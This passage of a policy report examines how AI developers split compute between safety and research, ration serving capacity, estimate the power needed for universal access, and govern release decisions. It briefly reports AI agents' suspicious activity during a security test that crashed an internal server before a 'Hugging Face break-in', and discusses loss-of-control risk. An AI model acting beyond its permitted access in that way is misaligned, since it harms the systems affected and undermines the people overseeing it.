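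Neither measure shows which teams lose compute when chips run short. One company might reserve five units of compute for safety that no other team can use. Another might assign ten units but let product teams borrow them during a launch. The second company would report more safety compute for most of the year, but it might have almost none left in the week before a release, when safety tests matter most. To measure priority, a company could compare safety teams with other teams during a shortage, recording what fraction of each team's requests was met and how long each team waited.

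The priority given to safety work can also be misleading, because a company may speed up the tests it needs to launch a product while slower alignment research waits. If safety teams have learned to ask for little, a record of granting every request doesn't show that they have enough compute. They also need the right kind of access. A team studying how Astra behaves needs to use Astra in the secure environment that runs it, and can't substitute spare time on older chips with an older model.

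The most informative disclosure would state what the company counts as safety work and how much compute its safety teams requested, received and used. The amount used matters as well as the amount received, because a team without enough engineers may be unable to use all its compute.

### Research compute as a safety matter

Some people concerned about safety worry more about the size of the research budget than about the safety budget. More research compute allows more experiments and more agents, so capabilities improve faster and there is less time to find out whether each new model is safe. Fortune (2026) describes the fear that recursive self-improvement could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems advance beyond people's ability to control them. OpenAI writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". On this view, a company that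 doubles both its research compute and its safety compute may still increase the danger, because laws, outside evaluators and the company's own judgment don't get faster when it adds compute.

The main argument against limiting all research compute is that safety research needs the same machines, so a limit would slow it along with other AI research. Alignment researchers have to train models to test their methods, and the most important methods have to work on the largest models. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research.

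The reply is a good argument against cutting everything equally, but a much weaker one against moving compute from capabilities to safety. In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute matter about equally, so with the same number of people, the rate of progress varies with the square root of compute. Suppose a company moves 10 of its 100 units of research compute from capabilities to safety, so that capabilities falls from 90 units to 80 and safety rises from 10 to 20. Capabilities research slows by about 6 percent (√(80/90) ≈ 0.94), while safety research speeds up by about 41 percent (√(20/10) ≈ 1.41).

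Some research may count as both safety and product work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Moving chips from research to customers also may not slow development, since Friar describes a cycle in which revenue pays for the next round of compute.

The calculation also assumes that safety researchers can use the extra chips. If 30 people already have all the compute they can use, another ten units will help little until the company hires more people or has AI agents it trusts to do the work. In that case, slowing capabilities research would do more for safety than giving safety researchers more compute.

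## How serving capacity is rationed, and what serving everyone would take

A developer still has to divide the compute it reserves for customers among them. Demand for inference changes by the hour and jumps when a new model comes out, but the number of chips changes little from week to week. When requests exceed capacity, a developer can charge more, make people wait, turn them away or answer with a smaller model, and different people lose out under each option.

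### The instruments and who loses first

When a developer charges per token, customers ration their own use. If a long task costs $5 in tokens, a bank that values the result at $200 will buy it, and a student who values it at $2 won't. Doubling the price during a shortage would first drive out people whose tasks are worth little to them and people who have little money.

Subscriptions work differently because, after the monthly fee, each request is free until the allowance runs out. A few people can therefore use most of the capacity. If 90 subscribers use one unit each and ten use 50 each, those ten account for 85 percent of the total. A usage cap restricts heavy users first, and most subscribers never notice it. If the developer instead stops selling the plan, as OpenAI did with its $200 plan in September, new customers can't sign up, while existing heavy users keep their access.

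On its API, Anthropic enforces rate limits with a method called a token bucket, which Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes. The bucket holds a customer's unused allowance. Each request takes some out, and the bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has a limit of 500,000 input tokens a minute on the lowest standard tier, so the bucket refills by about 8,333 tokens a second. If it can hold one minute's allowance, it works like this:

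1. The customer starts with 500,000 tokens and sends a request that uses 400,000, which leaves 100,000.
2. The next request needs 350,000, so the customer is 250,000 short.
3. After 30 seconds the bucket has gained 250,000 tokens, and the request goes through.

If the allowance reset at the start of each minute instead, the customer could send 500,000 tokens at the end of one minute and another 500,000 a second later. With the bucket, it could send at most about 508,000 in that second. A smaller bucket allows smaller bursts, and Anthropic warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second.

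Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's usage can grow. Each minute, the customer can go one step above its recent peak. If the peak is 200,000 tokens a minute and the step is 50,000 (invented figures), the customer needs six minutes to reach 500,000. A small business whose app suddenly becomes popular may get errors during those minutes, even though it is under its main limit. Anthropic describes its limits as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums".

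With a priority queue, customers choose how long they are willing to wait. OpenAI's *Flex processing* describes a cheap service for work that isn't urgent, with slower replies and "occasional resource unavailability". Fast mode costs more than the standard service. Suppose OpenAI's chips can handle 100 requests a second, and 30 Fast, 60 Standard and 30 Flex requests arrive. If faster tiers always go first, 20 of the Flex requests have to wait. If Fast requests rise to 50, all the Flex requests and ten of the Standard ones have to wait. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that when Fast service is already slow and a customer's traffic is growing too quickly, OpenAI may process some of that customer's Fast requests at the Standard speed and price.

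A large customer can avoid much of this rationing by reserving capacity. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* lets a customer buy a set number of tokens per minute on one model, in advance, for at least 30 days. When demand is high, customers without a reservation share what is left. Reserved chips may also sit idle while other people wait, unless the developer lets others use them in the meantime.

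Routing requests to smaller models turns nobody away, but some people get worse answers. People with hard questions are affected most, and they may not find out, because a small model's wrong answer can be worded as confidently as a right one.

Advertising helps pay for serving some users who pay little or nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* said that planned ads on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, would help keep both affordable. More expensive plans stay ad-free. Advertisers usually pay less to reach people in poor countries, so a developer that considered only revenue would cut free users there first.

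### Altman's priority order of August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and users soon complained about tighter limits. Altman then published an unusually explicit list of priorities, which The Stack, a technology news site, reported:

1. Paying ChatGPT users would get more total usage than they had before GPT-5.
2. API demand came next, up to the capacity OpenAI had already allocated and promised. That left room for API use to grow by about 30 percent.
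3. OpenAI would then improve the quality of the free version.
4. New API demand beyond that came last.

Subscribers got a promise they could check against their old limits, but free users got no number. Free users still came ahead of new business customers who would have paid, so Altman wasn't ranking people by revenue alone. The list covered only customers, and left open whether OpenAI would take chips from research before it cut anyone's allowance.

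### Current limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI now offers free users unlimited text chats, but only with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model according to Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT*. The table draws on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the help page for Go, and the voice limits OpenAI set in September. Work is ChatGPT's agent for office tasks, and Codex is its agent for programming.

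| Plan | Price a month | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Unlimited text chats with Luna; separate caps on files, images and other tools |
| Go | Under $20 | Unlimited text chats; higher caps than Free; 3 hours of voice a day with a smaller voice model |
| Plus | $20 | More models; priority at busy times; 3 hours of voice a day |
| Pro 100 | $100 | More Work and Codex usage; 15 hours of voice a day |
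| Pro 200 | $200 | More usage than Pro 100; unlimited voice |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The most usage; access to the Ultrafast mode |

How much work an allowance covers depends on the speed the user chooses. Fast mode uses it up 2.5 times as quickly as Standard and Ultrafast eight times as quickly, so an allowance that covers 40 tasks at Standard speed covers 16 in Fast mode and five in Ultrafast. Business customers' limits for GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra that reasons longest, also vary by plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists 15 messages a month on the Standard plan and 50 a week on Premium.

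OpenAI's recent changes have mostly protected its more expensive plans. In August it restored a cap on usage in any five-hour period for Plus but not for Pro, to manage its compute (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). In the autumn it doubled the Work and Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 plans and left Plus unchanged. Around the start of December it merged the allowances for ordinary chats and Codex into one on Plus, Pro and Business. Subscribers could now reach their limit up to "40% faster", according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. At that rate, an allowance that used to last five hours would last a little over three and a half. The subscriber in the headline was using theirs far faster, but one complaint doesn't show what is typical.

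Anthropic also uses two caps for Claude Code, its programming agent. One covers a five-hour window that starts with the user's first message, and the other covers a week. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) explains that the first limits short bursts and the second limits sustained heavy use. In May Anthropic raised the weekly cap by 50 percent as a temporary offer, then kept extending it. In August it warned that capacity might be tight. It then announced a permanent increase of 25 percent over the original cap from 14 September, which the blogger Reece (2026) called "actually bad news". A subscriber who started with 100 units had 150 during the offer and 125 afterwards, a cut of 17 percent.

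Anthropic had more difficulty including Fable 5, its strongest public model at the time, in its subscription plans. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reports that Anthropic announced subscribers would have to pay for the model by usage from 8 July. Anthropic then extended access several times. On 20 July it decided to include Fable in the expensive Max and Team Premium plans, at about half the normal usage limits. Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, reports that subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits, though they received a one-time gift of $100, and that Anthropic blamed unexpectedly high demand.

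When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November, it gave longer-standing Max subscribers more resets of their Fable usage. According to its German help page, *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, Max subscribers got one reset if they had subscribed for less than six months, two if they had subscribed for up to a year, and three if they had subscribed for longer. Pro subscribers could use Fable for a week, up to half their weekly limit, and got one reset. The offer excluded free users.

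API customers face tighter limits on Fable than on Anthropic's other models. On the lowest standard tier, they can use 100,000 output tokens a minute with Fable 5.2 and 400,000 with Claude Opus 5.5. The tier also caps their spending at $500 a month. If Fable 5.2 costs $50 per million output tokens, as Fable 5 did at launch, a customer using all 100,000 tokens a minute would reach that cap in 100 minutes.

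Google's plans have followed the same pattern. In September 2025 it limited free users of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest widely available model, to five requests a day, while subscribers got 100 on the $20 plan and 500 on the $250 plan.

### The power needed to serve everyone

A rough estimate of what universal access would take needs only one formula:

average power = people × tokens per person per day × energy per token ÷ 86,400

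If 8 billion people each used 100,000 tokens a day, at an assumed 1 joule per token, serving them would take an average of about 9.3 gigawatts. That is 8 billion × 100,000 joules divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day, since one watt is one joule per second. At 10 million tokens each, it would take 926 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of all the electricity the world generates.

In tests reported in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a chat reply averaged about 700 tokens, and an answer to a hard problem, with reasoning, averaged about 7,000. At that rate, 100,000 tokens a day is enough for about 14 reasoned answers, which is plenty for most people's questions. An agent that works all day can use around 10 million tokens, enough for about 1,400 such answers, which is more than anyone could read in a day.

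The assumed 1 joule falls within the range that researchers have found for open-weight models:

- Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 joules per token for chat and 0.31 for reasoning, using a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on Nvidia's B200 chip.
- *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.37 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters.
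- *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring the efficiency of inference, collects figures from 1.1 to 3.5 joules for models with about 65 billion parameters on the older H100 chip.

| Energy per token | Power at 100,000 tokens a day each | Power at 10 million tokens a day each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 joules | 1.4 gigawatts | 139 gigawatts |
| 0.31 joules | 2.9 gigawatts | 287 gigawatts |
| 1 joule | 9.3 gigawatts | 926 gigawatts |
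| 3.5 joules | 32 gigawatts | 3,241 gigawatts |

The lowest figures are too low for a whole data centre because Chung and colleagues measured only the GPUs, which use 50 to 70 percent of the total power. Including cooling and other equipment would multiply the figures by 1.4 to 2. Traffic also varies, so if the busiest hour brings twice the average, the developer needs twice the capacity that average traffic requires or has to make people wait.

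Energy per token also depends on how a developer runs the model. Processing many requests together can cut it by a factor of three to five but slows replies, which is one reason customers who can wait are cheap to serve. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that every request uses a fixed amount of energy in addition to the energy used for each token. If the fixed amount is 100 joules and each token adds 0.2 (invented figures), a 500-token answer uses 200 joules, or 0.4 per token, and a 5,000-token answer uses 1,100, or 0.22 per token. The longer answer uses less energy per token but over five times as much in total. In practice, long answers can lose this per-token advantage because they fill the chip's memory and leave room for fewer requests at once.

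OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and told investors it planned to have 30 by 2030, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. It had already identified 8 gigawatts, and a source said it could see where another 14 would come from, which leaves 8 to find. Reaching 30 would take growth of about 74 percent a year, slower than the threefold annual growth of 2023 to 2025, but OpenAI would have to add far more capacity each year. OpenAI also estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, though it had a reason to estimate its rival's capacity low because it was writing to its own investors.

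If OpenAI had used all 1.9 gigawatts to serve the whole world at 1 joule per token, everyone would have got about 20,500 tokens a day, or three reasoned answers. With 30 gigawatts, everyone would get about 324,000 tokens a day. Both figures assume that no power goes to research. If 40 percent of the 30 gigawatts went to serving customers, everyone would get about 130,000 tokens a day. The power in OpenAI's plan therefore looks sufficient to give every person a useful everyday assistant, but not an agent that works all day.

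### The cost in money, and how far it could fall

Giving 8 billion people the $2,400 of inference a day that OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost $19.2 trillion a day at list prices. The world's entire yearly output would pay for about six days of it, or two months if OpenAI's costs were a tenth of its prices. If the $2,400 all went on Astra's output tokens, at $50 per million, each person would use 48 million tokens a day. At 1 joule per token, that would take about 4,400 gigawatts, which is more than the world generates. This power estimate is only a rough guide, because researchers also use a lot of cheaper input tokens, but "a personal AGI" for everyone can't soon mean as much inference as a developer's own researcher uses.

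The energy needed per task is falling, and savings from different sources multiply. The measurements in *Position* imply that design changes cut a model's energy per token by a factor of about three, and the paper describes a factor of ten as plausible if developers also store the weights more compactly. Chung and colleagues found that the B200 typically used 35 percent less energy per token than the H100. Models can also finish a task in fewer tokens. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol led a comparison of coding agents while using 54 percent fewer output tokens than another leading model. If a developer used a third of the energy per token and 54 percent fewer tokens, each task would take about 15 percent as much energy as before.

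With 30 gigawatts and 0.1 joules per token, OpenAI could give everyone about 3.2 million tokens a day if it used that power for nothing else. That is a fifteenth of 48 million. The researcher's $2,400 a day would have to fall by a factor of 2,400 to reach $1, which would take about 11 years if costs halve every year, or less than three and a half if they fall tenfold every year. Even at $1 a day each, serving 8 billion people would cost $2.9 trillion a year.

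By then, the researcher will probably be using far more. Friar expects cheaper AI to increase total use because more tasks become worth doing, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. This is already happening among OpenAI's researchers, whose use rose fourfold in two months. Falling costs can therefore give everyone what a researcher has today within a decade or so without narrowing the gap between researchers and everyone else. That gap matters to someone who competes with the researcher for a job or a discovery and needs an equally good model, but not to someone who wants help with a tax form, for which an adequate model is enough.

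### Rules for sharing scarce capacity

Most of the limits above give more capacity to people who can pay more. This brings in money for more chips, and nobody at the company has to judge whose work matters. Friar defends this approach with the principle that OpenAI's business model should "scale with the value intelligence delivers". But what people will pay also depends on how much money they have. If a trader spends $50 on a slightly better forecast and a patient can spend only $5 on understanding a diagnosis, the trader gets the chips, even though the patient may benefit more.

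An equal minimum would give everyone the same basic allowance before anyone could buy more. Altman wants to put "a lot of compute power into the hands of everyone", and ChatGPT's unlimited free text comes closest to that in practice. Such a minimum takes a lot of capacity because it also goes to people who hardly need it. At 1 joule per token, each extra 100,000 tokens a day for everyone takes another 9.3 gigawatts that could have gone to hospitals or vaccine research. To save capacity, a developer may offer a model that is too weak for the people who have nowhere else to turn.

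Those people would come first if developers allocated capacity by need. A parent with a sick child and no doctor nearby has a stronger claim than someone who wants a birthday poem. But developers would have to find out who has the greater need. If medical questions got priority, many people would describe theirs as medical, and checking would mean asking a worried parent for private details.

A developer could also favour work that benefits the public, including people who never use the model. If a laboratory uses its allowance to find a new antibiotic, millions of people may benefit. But someone has to predict which projects will succeed, and the developer isn't neutral. OpenAI or Anthropic could decide that its own research will benefit the public most, and keep the computing capacity for itself.

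Defenders of important software have a special claim to computing capacity just before a powerful model becomes widely available, which is also why developers vet them for early access. Altman wrote in April that society needs to use such models "rapidly" to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Early access helps much less if defenders then have to wait for chips. But this priority could continue indefinitely, because each stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed. Many defenders are also rich companies that could pay for their own capacity. Limiting the priority to a fixed period around each release would keep much of the benefit.

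Developers can combine these rules. Out of 100 units of capacity, a company might set aside 30 for a free minimum and 10 for defenders, and sell the other 60. Who loses capacity first in a shortage matters more than the split. If a fault leaves only 80 units working, and paying customers keep their 60 and defenders their 10, free users get 10 units instead of 30, so their minimum was never guaranteed. Altman's 2025 order of priority had the same weakness, because it promised subscribers more usage before it offered free users anything.

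## Who inside the company can approve or stop a release

Altman signed the 2025 list that ranked customers for access to scarce chips. It is harder to find out who decides that a model is safe enough to sell. When OpenAI explained why it could release Astra, it named no person or committee as the decision-maker.

People inside a company influence a release through advice, approval or veto. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore. An approver has to agree before the model is released. A body with a veto can stop a release that others have approved, but if it does nothing, or never hears about a problem, the release goes ahead.

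### OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on a release and accepts the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees from across the company, advises on that decision. Staff write one report for the group on what the model can do and another on how its safeguards perform. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are strong enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one year at a time.

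The group depends on evidence from testers, whose status is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit that controls the company, the OpenAI Foundation, can overrule the chief executive. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. It also requires a contract giving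 the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had not published the contract's wording by September 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell whether each major model needs the committee's consent or can be released unless the committee objects.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told reporters in 2025 that it could request delays but wouldn't say whether it ever had (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring but had called the final terms a substantial improvement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The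 group notes that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

Its independence is less certain. Kolter can't be a director of the company, though he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. According to Not For Private Gain, every other Foundation director also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, but the two states describe that promise differently. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls for at least two directors, including Kolter, who stay off the company's board. Under California's version, one "current" director besides Kolter will serve only the Foundation, which seems to mean someone already in office in 2025.

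Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September. If he has no seat on the company's board, his appointment would satisfy Delaware's wording but perhaps not California's. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) doesn't mention the company's board. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three, so at least one member of the committee is very worried about the models it oversees.

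All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The Foundation could change that, because its agreement with California obliges the company to supply, free of charge, the employees, models and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation's board makes the final decision in a dispute.

The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in show why staff would help. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the company resumed such tests. The committee's remit includes model development, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in.

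### What a sale of OpenAI shares would change

A public sale of shares would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, however much of the company's value investors own. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to create most new shares that carry a vote on directors, though not for shares it issues to buy other businesses. In California's document, only the power to appoint directors is described as "sole", not the power to remove them, so it is unclear whether other shareholders could also remove a director.

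The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but no automatic veto. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would stay in force after a listing.

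When OpenAI's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". The rule binds directors acting as a board, and California's document doesn't mention decisions that the chief executive makes alone.

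### Anthropic

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues then look for weaknesses in it, but their comments are only advisory. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, both decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans based on it can go ahead. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

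The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after it is made. Under an earlier version of the policy, decisions went to both bodies before Anthropic moved forward, according to a 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Now the two officers have to share an approved report with them promptly. The Board and the Trust have to approve the decision to go ahead only when marginal-risk reasoning plays a major role in it. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether that role is "major", or whether the rule, which applies to Risk Reports, also covers the separate analysis of a model released between them.

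Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days but doesn't promise to delay a launch until they finish.

The Trust's wider power is to elect directors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said the Trust would hold a special class of stock with the right to elect a growing number of directors, and eventually most of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. However, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Electing directors is also slow, so trustees who object to a model due out within days can try to persuade the current board but can't replace it in time.

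### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI publish much less about who decides. Google DeepMind has named several internal councils that review and approve its plans when a model reaches an alert level, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which of them, if any, can halt a release independently of executives. At Meta, research and product teams review the remaining risk, sometimes with a wider group, and "a leadership team" decides. Meta's framework doesn't say who is on that team. xAI's 2025 framework assigns owners to particular risks but doesn't define how the company reaches a decision. It also says that a model's benefits may outweigh a risk identified in testing.

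| Developer | Advice | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and critics | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the Board and Trust | None specific to releases |
| Google DeepMind | Not clear | Internal councils, for response plans | Not clear |
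| Meta | Research and product teams; sometimes a wider group | An unnamed leadership team | None named |
| xAI | Owners of particular risks | Not defined | None named |

The 2026 index's panel of seven experts graded the companies on governance and accountability, giving Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The grades are based on public documents and the companies' own survey answers, so a company with good private procedures could still score badly, but it could also drop those procedures without outsiders noticing.

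### Changing the rules and checking that people follow them

A developer can change its own rule instead of breaking it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides. For its legal framework, OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", then publishes them within 30 days of making them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

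Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to warn the public in advance. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as the Trust's right to an outside review. Others weakened it. Until July, Anthropic had to show the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, but now it has to show it to only 200 or more employees. OpenAI, by contrast, did not update its Preparedness Framework in time. The document said that the company expected to update it before any model reached the "Critical" level, but Astra reached that level first.

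Internal auditors, who are independent of the project they review, check whether staff follow the rules and could catch failures that no release committee would see. An auditor who tested whether safeguards were switched on might have discovered that Anthropic had left its biology filter off contractors' chats for eleven months. The EU's code of practice asks companies to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that risk management works. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. OpenAI's framework provides for independent security audits. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of audit in Meta's or xAI's 2025 frameworks.

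Employees are the other main check. Anyone at OpenAI can report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of the advisory group's findings. Anthropic takes anonymous reports, offers more than one recipient, and updates its Board on them every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a Board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, according to the 2026 index, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

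Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they acted within its norms and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR, says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. OpenAI says in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that all three broke rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI added in an internal memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

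Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the dismissals as proof that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than itself. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, and neither side has published the evidence needed to settle the dispute. But even if OpenAI is right, colleagues may become more cautious because they can't tell which conversations were improper. The three researchers ask for written rules on what staff may share with evaluators, which would help whether or not OpenAI is right.

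The law might not protect such conversations. California's Senate Bill 53 bars large frontier developers from retaliating against employees who manage serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The report has to go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on it. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on that list. The law also requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it.

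### Decisions about computing power and access

Safety bodies have much less say over who gets chips. If testers need 1,000 chips for three weeks before a launch but get them for only one week, the Safety Advisory Group will receive weaker evidence, although nobody has overruled it. OpenAI's framework leaves decisions about resources to leadership. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to ensure there are enough resources to carry out the policy, and also reviews major contracts, but the policy gives the officer no budget or reserve of chips.

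Some access decisions fall within their remit. The Preparedness Framework applies when a significant change in how people can use a model makes the earlier safety analysis outdated. Publishing the model's weights would qualify, and opening a trusted tier to thousands more people might. Cutting free users' allowance wouldn't, even though it affects far more people. Large contracts are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

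### When a rival has just released

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group concludes on a Monday that a new OpenAI model needs four more weeks of work on its safeguards. A rival released a similar model with weaker safeguards the week before. OpenAI has promised the model to large customers by Friday, and each week of delay would cost it $50 million.

The chief executive can overrule the advisory group that day. He could also use the framework's clause on rivals, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards under certain conditions. When OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released one. Its previous policy, according to Fortune, had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The advisory group gives its view on whether the clause's conditions are met, but leadership makes that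 decision too.

The Safety and Security Committee could still stop the launch, and the rule against weighing shareholders' interests bars its members from counting the $200 million. But executives could tell them that without the revenue OpenAI will fall behind a less careful company, which would be bad for humanity. The members may consider that argument because it is about the mission. Their decision would then depend largely on whether they heard the advisory group's objection directly or only in leadership's summary. The framework lets the committee demand reports, but it doesn't require anyone to send it a dissent before the launch.

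At Anthropic, the result would depend on the officers' argument. If they relied heavily on the rival's release, the Board and the Trust would both have to approve the launch, so either could stop it. If they argued instead that the model's own risk was low, they could approve it themselves, even if their experts objected. This gives them a reason to describe the risk as low. The Trust could order an outside review, but it would probably finish weeks after Friday. At Google DeepMind and Meta, the outcome would depend on people whom outsiders can't identify. xAI's framework would allow the company to decide that the benefits were worth the risk.

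### Whether insiders can restrain management

Many critics doubt that people appointed by management can stand up to it. Members of OpenAI's advisory group are appointed by the executives they advise, who also decide after a year whether to reappoint them. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's power to override the group.

A defender of the present system could reply that insiders see the raw evidence early, while outsiders often get a summary late. An objection also carries some weight even when the chief executive can ignore it, because OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and the committee or a court may later ask why leadership overruled it. Kolter's testimony supports part of this, since the committee obtained two formal delays without pushback. But the lack of pushback may also mean that the delays were short or caused little disruption. The committee's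 members also answer to the Foundation, so their success is weak evidence that people who answer to Altman could do the same.

Formal independence also has limits. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which had full legal authority to do so, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. A committee that halted a profitable launch today would face pressure from staff who own valuable shares and customers who have planned around the launch. It would need to persuade enough of them to support its decision, which is difficult when its proceedings are confidential.

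Smaller changes would help without taking the decision away from the chief executive. The Foundation could appoint the advisory group's chair, and members could serve longer terms that executives can't cut short. Any override could also go automatically to the Safety and Security Committee, with the group's objection attached, so that the committee has time to act before the release.

### Giving the public a say

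Developers have asked the public how models should behave, but rarely whether to release them. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views on the rules its models should follow. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles performed about as well as one trained on the company's and showed less bias in tests. The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on principles chosen by the public, but Anthropic decided what to ask and did not have to act on the results.

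State officials are the public's main representatives in OpenAI's release decisions. The company's senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026.

One common proposal is a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot and briefed over several weekends. An assembly would be better at deciding in advance how much risk people will accept than at judging a single model, because the evidence about a model may include details that would help someone build a weapon, and the decision may have to come within days. Suppose a model would bring new medicines a year earlier but carried a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people. Experts can estimate the odds, but they have no special authority to decide whether the trade-off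 is fair to those who might die. An American assembly would have no authority to decide that for people elsewhere who face the same risk, so its members would have to come from many countries. A company could keep the final say and still commit its safety committee to explaining publicly, before a release, any decision to exceed the assembly's limit.

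## What the law requires a developer to publish and to follow

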